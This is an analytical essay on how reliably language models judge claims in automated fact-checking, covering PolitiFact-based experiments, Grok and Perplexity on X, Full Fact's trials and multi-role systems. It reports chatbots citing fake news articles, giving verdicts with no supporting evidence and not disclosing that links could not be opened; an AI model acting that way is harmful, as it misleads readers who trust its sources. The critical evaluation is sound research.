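# Reliability of language-model verdicts in automated fact-checking, and the case for requiring sources and checkable reasoning

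## How automated fact-checking works and why checkable verdicts are called for

Fact-checking means finding out whether a claim is true and publishing the answer. A claim is a statement about the world that someone can check against evidence. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) excludes "cubist art is beautiful" because it is an opinion, and "I woke up at 7 am today" because nobody could collect the evidence. The answer is a verdict, a label such as true, false, mixed or not enough evidence.

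Automated fact-checking uses software to find evidence on a claim and give a verdict, with or without human review. The software is now very often a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Some of these systems serve professional fact-checkers. Others answer anyone who types a claim into a chatbot or asks about a post on social media, and no professional reviews those verdicts before the reader sees them.

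Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, built a language-model fact-checking system at the University of Zurich and measured how often it agreed with professional fact-checkers. They concluded that people must be able to verify its verdicts and reasoning, since even rare errors could do great damage. This conclusion seems reasonable, but it may not follow from their findings. To see why, it helps to know what human and machine verdicts are based on.

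### What a human fact-check contains

A 2016 article from PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates political statements, is a good example, partly because Quelle and Bovet later tested their system on the same claim. In August 2016 Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, said that the Obama administration had given Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". Carroll (2016), in *Donald Trump’s Mostly False claim that $400 million payment to Iran*, reported that the United States flew $400 million in cash to Iran that January, on the day Iran released five American prisoners, and held on to the money until three of them were in the air. But the United States owed Iran the money. The shah's government had paid it in 1979 for military parts that never arrived because of a revolution, and Iran had filed a claim for it in 1981 with a tribunal in The Hague. Carroll consulted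 five people who study Iran and national security. Most considered the word "ransom" inaccurate, and only one was willing to use it for the payment. PolitiFact rated the statement Mostly False. The article ends with a list of its sources, which are fourteen documents and five interviews.

A full fact-check thus contains a claim, the evidence on it, a verdict, and the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the verdict. Adair (2013) explains in *Principles of PolitiFact* that the site publishes its sources to "help readers judge for themselves whether they agree with the ruling". The writer recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides it. The six ratings are True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, and Pants on Fire, which is for ridiculous falsehoods. A Half True statement is partly right but omits important details or takes things out of context, while a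 Mostly False one has some truth in it but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. These definitions are so close that two careful people could easily disagree about which one fits a statement. PolitiFact also judges a statement by the information available when the speaker made it.

A professional fact-checker may need several hours or days to check one claim. The Reporters' Lab, a centre at Duke University that tracks fact-checking, counted 976 fact-checks by American state and local outlets between 1 January 2022 and that year's Election Day. These covered more than 1,300 claims, while thousands of others went unchecked. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports that the number of fact-checking projects worldwide levelled off and then fell in 2024, amid funding shortages and heavy political pressure, while generative AI lets people produce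 false articles very quickly. These pressures explain the interest in automating the work.

### From claim to verdict, step by step

Researchers usually divide automated fact-checking into stages and build software for each. Guo and colleagues describe three: detecting claims, retrieving evidence, and verifying claims, which covers both the verdict and the reasons for it. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a recurring research competition, lists five tasks, including a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim. A system built on a language model is easiest to understand as a sequence of six steps.

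Automated fact-checking begins with choosing a claim. Software that scans debates or social media typically ranks statements by "check-worthiness", which roughly means whether the public would want to know if they are true. Guo and colleagues warn that this is subjective, and that the general public may rank a falsehood about a marginalised group lower than one about the majority. In a chatbot, users choose the claims, so the mix depends on what they ask about. The base rate, which is the share of claims submitted for checking that are false, can differ a great deal between settings.

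Next the system writes a search query. Some earlier systems searched Google for the claim word for word and took the first ten results. A language model writes its own query, which is an improvement if the query is about the right thing. If it isn't, the later steps can draw only on the wrong documents and whatever the model retains from training.

In the retrieval step, the system searches for documents and passes all or part of them to the model. Search engines rank pages by relevance, but a relevant page may be unreliable or may not settle the claim. Most systems still trust the source, so in practice a "true" claim is one that agrees with whatever the search returned. Guo and colleagues point this out and therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

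The model then combines the retrieved text with its stored knowledge, which is what it retains from training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two. Five openly available models labeled claims as supported or refuted, first with no evidence, then with the correct evidence, and then with that evidence placed at various depths in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. On one set of claims, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 62% of the time from the claim alone and 82% with the evidence. When the evidence was in the middle of the longest text, accuracy fell to 52%, worse than with no evidence at all. Models generally did better when the evidence was near the beginning or end. The larger Qwen3-32B was much steadier, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.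 Still, the experiment shows that a system can retrieve the right document and use it poorly.

A model can also judge a claim by its wording, since false claims often have a recognisable style. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) therefore includes a condition in which models see only the claim, to measure how well they predict the label without evidence. A correct verdict reached this way gives readers little reason to trust the model's verdict on the next claim, which may be false but well written.

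After reading the evidence, the system gives a verdict. A well-designed system can rate a claim true, false or somewhere in between, or abstain if the evidence is insufficient. A system that cannot abstain has to rate the claim even when its search fails.

The last step is the justification, the text a system gives as its reasons for a verdict. It can be flawed whether or not the verdict is correct. A sentence may cite a source that doesn't say what the sentence claims, which is a problem of citation support. The text may also be plausible and well sourced but lack faithfulness, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict. Guo and colleagues add that a list of retrieved documents is a weak justification because it leaves out how the system used them.

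A plausible explanation of a verdict may not give the reasons behind it, as one competition task in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* shows. Entrants build systems that write a full fact-checking article, with citations, for a verdict the organisers supply in advance, so the article cannot be a record of how anyone reached that verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes one of the entries, repeats an observation from Guo and colleagues' survey that researchers have given less attention to justifications than to verdicts, even though readers depend on the justifications.

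### Quelle and Bovet's system

Quelle and Bovet covered every step except the first, taking their claims from existing fact-checks. They connected two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to Google using the ReAct ("reasoning and acting") method, in which a model alternates between writing out what to do next and doing it.

The prompt contains the claim, the speaker and the date. It instructs the model to research the claim with Google, consider sources, context and date, and return one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "uncertain", with reasons and the web domains of its sources. The model writes a query, and Google returns ten previews, each with a title, a link and a short extract. The model then either answers or writes another query. After three rounds, the program ends the search, and the model must give a final answer based on the results so far.

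Two design choices affect how far one can trust the results. Quelle and Bovet removed the fact-checking sites in their data from the search results, because the system could otherwise have copied the published verdict. They also showed the model only previews of web pages. When they tried whole pages, the text exceeded what the models could take in, and supplying only the most relevant passages of each page brought no improvement.

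One example shows the system working as intended. A viral image from March 2020 carried the claim that Bernie Sanders "only had 3,444 votes" in Nevada. The model searched for "Bernie Sanders Nevada 2020 votes count", and one preview, from the *Washington Post*, showed the figure 6,788 beside Sanders's name. The model answered False and cited the *Post* as its source, which a reader could check in a minute.

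### Two published failures

The preprint of *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) reproduces the queries, the first results and the final answers for two claims that the system got wrong, each at a different step.

For the payment to Iran, the model's queries were reasonable. It searched first for the payment itself and then for its purpose. Retrieval also worked, returning a *Time* article titled "$400 Million: Why the U.S. Owed Iran in the First Place", a *New York Times* preview describing the administration's position that the money was part of a settlement, and a CNN fact-check of later Trump tweets about the payments. The system still answered "half-true". Its stated reason was that people dispute the word "ransom" and that the answer depends on how one understands it.

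So the model went wrong in reading what it found and in reaching a verdict. A headline contained the decisive fact, that the United States owed the money, but the justification omits it. Carroll had weighed the two accounts and found one stronger, whereas the model reported a dispute and gave an intermediate verdict. It left its third search unused. The printed answer also names no source, although the prompt required one, so a reader would have had nothing to check.

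The beer case failed earlier. In September 2014 Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, said, "Miller Brewing is not a U.S. company any more. Neither is Anheuser-Busch." Nelson (2014), in *Paul Ryan says Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch are no longer American companies*, rated this True for PolitiFact. South African Breweries had bought Miller in 2002, and by 2014 Miller's corporate parent was in London. InBev, a conglomerate with headquarters in Belgium, had bought Anheuser-Busch in 2008.

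The model made a single search, "Miller Brewing current ownership and headquarters". The query left out Anheuser-Busch, which is half of the claim, and looked for current ownership when the claim was about 2014. Ownership had changed again since Ryan spoke, and the results described Miller as an American brewery belonging to Molson Coors. The model's verdict was False, on the grounds that both were "still U.S. companies, although their ownership has changed". That reading is partly defensible, since Miller went on brewing in Milwaukee and "U.S. company" is a loose phrase. But Ryan was talking about foreign takeovers, and the system never looked up who owned either company in 2014.

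Unlike the Iran answer, this one came with four sources: Wikipedia, the US Department of Justice, the website BeerAdvocate and the broadcaster NPR. The BeerAdvocate preview mentions that SABMiller sold its stake in the American business in 2016, two years after Ryan's remark. A reader who opened that page with the date of the claim in mind would have had reason to doubt the verdict. Without that check, seeing four respectable-looking sources would probably have made a reader trust it more.

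A case that Quelle and Bovet count as a success deserves the same suspicion, because the system reached PolitiFact's label through bad reasoning. In April 2016 Trump said that Ted Cruz, a rival for the Republican nomination, was "mathematically out of winning the race". Both PolitiFact and the system rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact noted that Cruz needed at least 678 more delegates and the remaining primaries offered 674, though a few dozen uncommitted delegates elsewhere might still have supported him. The system reasoned that Cruz was not technically out because *Trump* had not yet reached the 1,237 delegates needed to win. That doesn't follow, since Cruz could be unable to reach that number whether or not Trump already had. A test that compares only labels counts the system's answer as correct.

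### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 3,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2022, with 500 for each rating. Both models judged each claim twice, once with search and once from the claim, speaker and date alone. Quelle and Bovet scored the answers with two labels, counting Half True and above as true and anything lower as false, and again with all six, where the model had to match the exact rating. The rows for single ratings below use the two-label score, and the averages are unweighted means over the six ratings.

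| PolitiFact's rating | GPT-3.5, no search | GPT-3.5, search | GPT-4, no search | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 92.2% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 93.9% |
| False | 81.6% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Mostly False | 79.6% | 71.1% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| Half True | 36.2% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Mostly True | 42.4% | 67.3% | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| True | 49.1% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Average, two labels | 63.5% | 73.3% | 75.2% | 78.2% |
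| Average, six labels | 24.7% | 27.9% | 36.7% | 34.4% |

These figures, which Quelle and Bovet call accuracy, are agreement rates, meaning the share of claims on which the model and PolitiFact give the same verdict. Either may be wrong, and a claim like the one about "U.S. companies" may not have a single right answer.

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the figures are dated, but the pattern is still instructive. Search raised agreement on two labels by about ten points for GPT-3.5 and by three for GPT-4. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain came from true statements, which it had far too often called false. GPT-4 gained ten points on true statements but lost four on false ones, with the worst drop on Mostly False claims, where agreement fell from 69% to 56%. The Iran claim is an example of that kind of error. I suspect a search turns up the element of truth in a misleading statement more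 readily than the fact that the speaker left out.

Neither model did well with six labels. The best score was 37%, compared with about 17% for blind guessing, and search made GPT-4 slightly worse. GPT-3.5 with search did not get a single Half True or Pants on Fire rating exactly right.

The paper's conclusion reports higher accuracy with search, above 80% and 89% "for non-ambiguous verdicts". These figures match the averages of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, respectively, on the two extreme ratings, True and Pants on Fire. The 89% figure therefore covers only the easiest third of the test and is not the system's overall accuracy. The results table also has no entry for "uncertain", so readers can't tell from it how often either model abstained. The sample has equal numbers of each rating, so half of its claims fall on the false side, which may not match the share of false claims among those people ask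 a chatbot about.

A model without search could also be recalling PolitiFact's published verdicts, since the articles are on the open web and may well have been in its training data. Quelle and Bovet looked for a drop in agreement on claims made after September 2021, when the main training data ended, and found none. They suggest that later rounds of training with human feedback added newer knowledge. That is possible, but the claims run only to 2022, so the comparison covers a short period after the cutoff. A model that judged claims by their style would also show no drop.

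In a second experiment, Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 on fact-checks in fourteen languages, after grouping the verdicts into four categories. They ran every non-English claim both in the original language and in a machine translation into English. Without search, the model agreed with the fact-checks far more often in translation, on 60% of Telugu claims compared with 27% in the original, and on 68% of Farsi claims compared with 41%. With search, the gap nearly disappeared for Telugu (84% in the original and 83% in translation) but remained for Azerbaijani (44% and 62%).

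With search, raw agreement was higher in the original language than in translation for five of the thirteen languages. Quelle and Bovet rely more on the F1 score, which gives less credit for always choosing the most common label. Translation improved that score in ten of the thirteen. They also caution against ranking the languages, because fact-checkers in different countries choose different sorts of claims. A safer conclusion is that the same claim could be judged differently depending on the language in which a person asked about it.

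### The argument for checkable verdicts

Quelle and Bovet's case takes up two sentences of their conclusion. In steps, it runs:

1. Language models make errors when they judge claims, and errors will remain.
2. Being wrong, "even if infrequently, may have devastating implications in today's information ecosystem".
3. So models cannot completely replace human fact-checkers, and users need means to verify both the verdict and the reasoning.

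In *Paper on The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, a short notice of the publication, Bovet writes that language models still make mistakes, so it is important to have ways of verifying their verdicts.

The experiments amply support the first premise for the models of 2023. Even with search, GPT-4 disagreed with PolitiFact on more than one claim in five. The experiments cannot show that better models will still make errors, but the Iran case gives a reason to expect some. Carroll's five experts did not all agree on what counts as a ransom, and better retrieval would not have resolved that.

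The second premise is an assertion. Quelle and Bovet counted matching labels, but did not measure how many people see a wrong verdict, whether those people believe it, or what they do next. Their introduction cites a World Economic Forum report that ranks misinformation and disinformation as the most dangerous short-term global risk, but that ranking covers false information in general, not the mistakes of fact-checking software. A wrong verdict on a medicine or a polling date could be much worse than one on who owns a brewery, and an error rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

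Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion also requires that people who can examine the reasons will do so, and will catch errors when they do. Otherwise the sources and reasoning don't help, and could even do harm, since a list of citations may encourage overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Quelle and Bovet leave it to future research whether users who critically examine the reasons and references can improve on the model's fact-checking. They also recommend the models for content moderation, where a platform may act on a verdict before any user has seen the reasons for it.

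Checkable verdicts are called for even when an error would not cause devastating harm, because professionals must be able to defend the verdicts they publish, and they cannot defend one that nobody can retrace. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in the summer of 2024 and concluded that a useful explanation must let the fact-checker replicate the check. It should trace the model's path to the verdict, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and gaps in the information. The beer verdict would have failed the last requirement, since it did not indicate that the system had never searched for Anheuser-Busch. However, the interviewees check claims for a living, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour may have neither the training nor the patience to retrace a verdict.

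## How often the verdicts are wrong

Published rates of agreement between language models and professional fact-checkers range from about 20% to 92%, and both figures come from one paper. Much of the spread comes from differences between tests in what a model could read, how many labels it had to choose from, and who picked the claims. An error rate is of little use without these details.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

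DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, used the same standard as Quelle and Bovet on a larger scale. They asked fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate claims from PolitiFact's archive, from its start in 2007 to October 2024. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

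In the first round, the researchers supplied no documents. Standard models had only their stored knowledge, as did reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A few models could use built-in web search. In the second round, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. The researchers had used GPT-3.5 to condense each article into one paragraph, and a search program selected the three, six or nine summaries that best matched the claim.

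DeVerna and colleagues score the answers mainly by macro F1, which takes some explaining. For a single rating, say Pants on Fire, precision is the share of the model's Pants on Fire verdicts that match PolitiFact's. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's Pants on Fire claims that the model also rated Pants on Fire. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best system in the study had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.64 on this rating, which gives an F1 of 0.78. Macro F1 is the plain average of the six ratings' F1 scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. PolitiFact had rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims False, so a program that always answered "False" would match PolitiFact on 31% of them but have a macro F1 of only 0.08.

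The table gives macro F1 for seven of the models, with the agreement rate in brackets. The curated columns are for six summaries per claim.

| Model | No documents | Web search | Curated summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 (27%) | 0.76 (77%) | 0.90 (86%) | 0.92 (92%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 (27%) | 0.57 (61%) | 0.89 (86%) | 0.81 (84%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 (32%) | 0.27 (29%) | 0.88 (84%) | 0.87 (83%) |
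| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 (26%) | – | 0.89 (85%) | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 (31%) | – | 0.89 (85%) | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 (42%) | – | 0.91 (87%) | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 (20%) | – | 0.38 (41%) | – |

Without documents, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's verdicts less often than a program that always answers "False" would have. The model with the highest score without search, o1, matched them on only 42% of claims. Where reasoning helped, it raised macro F1 by an average of 0.06, but one Gemini model did slightly worse with it.

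These scores look bad in good part because they use six labels. In Quelle and Bovet's experiment, GPT-4's agreement with PolitiFact roughly halved when the number of labels went from two to six. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true probably doesn't care about the difference between True and Mostly True, so a six-label score overstates how often that person would be misled.

Search raised GPT-4o's score from 27% to 77%, but the test largely measured whether the model could find a published verdict. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim it was rating. Another 36% contained no link, so the share that drew on the article may be higher. Finding published verdicts is useful for old claims, but the test is much weaker evidence of how well the model would rate a claim that nobody has checked yet. Search helped GPT-4 far less in Quelle and Bovet's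 earlier experiment, where the results did not include fact-checking sites. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which almost never produced a link, did slightly worse with search on.

The curated condition has a stronger form of the same weakness. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the summary of the right article was among the six provided 98% of the time, so the models almost always had the answer in front of them. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that "the key limitation" of language models is access to the right information, not how they reason over it. The experiment can't support the claim about reasoning, because copying a printed label takes very little reasoning. Removing the verdicts would have made it a far better test. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for the general reader, reports that accuracy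 improved by 233 percent. That figure is the average relative increase in macro F1. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 0.26 to 0.90.

Even with the summaries, GPT-4o disagreed with PolitiFact on 14% of claims. When it could also search, it disagreed on 8%. Judging by the scores for each label, about three-fifths of that 8% were claims PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire, most of which GPT-4o seems to have rated False. Those ratings are mistakes only if PolitiFact's distinction between false and ridiculous claims matters to the reader.

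Models rarely abstained, typically choosing "not enough information" on fewer than 10% of claims in the curated tests. When the search program failed to find the right summary, which happened on about 3% of claims, the models often gave a rating anyway. They also sometimes abstained when they had the right summary.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Most social media posts that people wonder about have no published fact-check. On X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, usually answers within about a minute. The AI search company Perplexity has had a similar bot there. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted these requests and tested a sample of the answers.

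The figures in *Fact-checking using AI* have changed from one version to the next. Indicator, a news site, reported almost 1.4 million requests from an early draft. The February 2026 version gives 1,671,841, and the September version, which added two authors and took the current title, gives 1,555,275. Both counts cover requests in English between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, quote the September figures, which are the ones to use.

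For the September version, three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. In the February version, based on 100 posts, Grok matched a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The bots' shortfall was statistically significant. With the larger sample, Grok no longer looked clearly worse than a second professional. The margin of error with 188 posts is about seven points either way, so a modest gap could still exist.

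The two bots also often disagreed with each other. In the February version, they gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated and opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6%. On the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply.

People seem to believe these answers. The February version reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

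### Why 58% agreement does not mean 42% error

Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 57.9% of posts, but some of the disagreements on the other 42% may be the fact-checkers' errors rather than Grok's. The fact-checkers can't all have been right, because they disagreed with each other in about 41% of comparisons. When two checkers give different verdicts on a claim that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, or about 20%.

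A toy model shows how much this matters. Suppose every post is simply true or false, each fact-checker has the same probability *p* of getting it right, and mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.593, which gives p ≈ 0.72.

Now let *g* be the probability that Grok is right. Grok agrees with a fact-checker when both are right or both are wrong, so

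pg + (1 − p)(1 − g) = 0.579, which gives g ≈ 0.68.

On these assumptions, Grok is wrong on about 32% of posts and the professionals on about 28%. The assumptions are too crude for these figures to serve as estimates. In particular, mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If Grok and a fact-checker both rely on the same mistaken news report, they will agree and both be wrong. Grok's real error rate could then be higher than 32%, possibly higher than 42%. An agreement rate alone can't show whether Grok is reliable.

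Some disagreements involve no mistake. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied medical fact-checking and found claims too vague for a definite verdict and labels that are inherently subjective. A claim that a treatment "works", for example, may not specify for whom or compared with what. They argue for treating fact-checking as an interactive communication problem, which would presumably mean finding out what the person wants to know before giving a verdict, a step that tests scoring one label per claim don't allow.

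The answer key can be doubtful even when the question looks factual. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of 12,600 answers from six commercial chatbots about the day's news, includes a question about what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The audit counts this as an error, which it was as a reading of that day's news, but a fact-checker would first want to know which figure was right.

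Agreement rates also depend on how mixed verdicts are counted. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge 600 of Grok's verdicts from early 2026, with 200 each of true, false and mixed. Where the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of the true verdicts and 80% of the false ones. But it was instructed to judge whether a post's central claim was accurate, so it had no answer that could match a mixed verdict. Counting the mixed verdicts as disagreements lowers agreement across the sample from 82% to 56%, which is closer to the 52.6% that Renault and colleagues found for the two bots. The newer answers may also be better, though these numbers don't show it.

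### Which claims go into the test

Professional fact-checkers mostly pick claims that they expect to be false. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". People who question posts on X seem much less selective. In a sample of their queries from January and February 2026, Grok gave some posts a true or false verdict, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". That figure depends on Grok being right, but Perplexity's judgments gave a similar one, 50.2%.

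This difference in base rates can change a model's accuracy score substantially even when the model stays the same. In Quelle and Bovet's two-label results, GPT-3.5 without search matched PolitiFact's verdicts on 92% of Pants on Fire claims and 49% of True ones. The model would score 89% if those two kinds of claim were mixed in the professionals' proportions, with 8% true, and 70% if they were mixed in the proportions of the X queries. A developer who tested it only on published fact-checks would not learn from the overall score how often it called true claims false.

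Grok rarely declines to answer. Among 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, it declined on 2.1% and gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%. Many of the claims users bring are minutes old and poorly documented, so a good checker would probably decline more often.

### Full Fact's trial on fresh claims

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing language models on claims before publishing its own verdicts, so that those verdicts could not leak into the answers. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before their article came out, then again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors.

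Full Fact's 39 entries can't be converted into an error rate because it doesn't say how many questions it asked. Nor is 39 the number of wrong answers, since one entry can cover several chatbots. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro share an entry for taking a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane to be real. Thirty-three of the entries date from before publication, and 27 of those concern a picture or a video. Grok mistook a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT took a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, dismissing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

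There were fewer errors about text, but some would be hard for a reader to spot. One Gemini model was asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and cited fake news articles as evidence.

After Full Fact published its articles online, the chatbots often corrected their answers, in several cases citing those articles. They made six errors in this second round, most of them repeats of earlier ones. In one case, Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

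Both companies that replied objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the developer interface, through which other software connects to a model, rather than the ChatGPT most people use. It also said that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is serious because many of the errors were about pictures. If a model cannot open a link, its verdict on the picture is a guess. It should have reported that it couldn't open the link, but failing to do so is a different fault from misjudging an image.

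Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through an unrepresentative channel. When Google retested the claims on the Gemini website, they "were consistently debunked". The retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, and by then Full Fact had published articles on the claims that a chatbot could look up. Full Fact sampled three Gemini models because it couldn't tell which version people were getting in the apps. X did not respond.

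In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the developer interface than as the public bot on X. Developer and public versions of a model do differ, but which one agrees more often seems to depend on the product.

Other work on breaking news is consistent with Full Fact's trial. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts on X from the June 2025 conflict and found that Grok's verifications were sometimes inaccurate and contradictory. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that, during the war that began in February 2026, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly by citing published fact-checks.

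Chatbots do much better on falsehoods that others have already documented. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These findings are compatible with Full Fact's, because NewsGuard can only test narratives it has already identified as false, so in most cases a debunking was probably online for the chatbot to find.

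### Larger models and more roles

When the evidence is thin, a developer can still spend more computing power on reading it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) compares three ways of doing so: using a larger model, asking the same model several times, and dividing the work among several roles. The study isolates the effect of reading unusually well because it leaves out retrieval and gives every system the same passages for each of 300 claims.

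The claims come from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Annotators had then broken each claim down into questions and answers. Each packet contained the annotated evidence for one claim, mixed with passages written for other claims on similar subjects. A system could rule that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was insufficient.

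The simplest system was a single judge, one model that read the packet and gave a verdict. A vote of five asked the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. In the most elaborate system, which the researchers call a Tribunal, one model proposed findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the packet, and a second looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Ordinary software checked that the quotations occurred in the passages. An auditor model then decided what each quotation established, without seeing which side it was meant to support. The software derived a verdict from the findings that survived, or abstained if none did.

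The table shows the models' results. A "decided" verdict is any verdict other than "not enough information", and the last column gives the number of decided verdicts that were wrong. Figures such as 9B and 27B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training.

| System | Correct, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Decided and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 50 |
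| Single judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 28 |
| Single judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 38 |
| Single judge, Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 79 | 22 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 212 | 49 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 166 | 36 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 153 | 32 |

The smallest model was the best single judge by the usual score, but the larger Qwen model lost points mostly by abstaining. It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model. When it did decide, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%), and it gave 28 wrong verdicts, excluding abstentions, compared with the smaller model's 50. The larger model is therefore the better choice, despite its lower score, if a wrong verdict does more damage than a missing one.

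The ranking also depends on the mix of claims in the sample. The two Qwen models did almost equally well on refuted claims, with 74 and 73 right out of 105. Nearly all of the gap came from supported claims, where the smaller model got 72 right and the larger one 44. Pavlíček and colleagues chose equal numbers of the two kinds, but about three in five claims in AVeriTeC are refuted. The gap would probably be narrower with AVeriTeC's original proportions.

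The Tribunal did no better than a vote that cost about the same to run. It abstained on almost half the claims, including 63 that a single judge using the same model had got right. Using a larger model as the auditor, or one from another developer, made little difference, and in every version between 77% and 81% of the verdicts the Tribunal reached were correct. The Tribunal was more useful as a second opinion. When its verdict replaced the judge's wherever it reached one, every judge improved by between 3 and 10 percentage points. The small Qwen judge went from 186 correct verdicts to 195, almost level with the vote. However, the Tribunal also overturned four or five of every hundred verdicts that the judge had got right.

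All of these are fairly small, openly available models in compressed form, and the researchers tested them with reasoning switched off. We can therefore infer little from the results about the largest commercial systems, but they give reason to doubt that a bigger model or a more elaborate procedure will fix the errors on its own.

In the last condition, the annotated evidence was removed, leaving only the passages about other claims. The systems still gave a decided verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a model can answer from stored knowledge, but a reader who checked the passages would usually find nothing to support them.

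### Answers that change

The vote of five also shows how unstable a single answer can be. The same model judged each claim five times from the same passages, with only their order changed, and the five verdicts were unanimous on 200 of the 300 claims. Switching from the single judge to the vote changed 8% of verdicts from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Pavlíček and colleagues had set the models to give their most predictable output, so the deliberate randomness that makes a chatbot phrase things differently each time doesn't explain these changes. In live use, search results also change from day to day, and the model may change too.

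Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, measures this in products that people use. Full Fact staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

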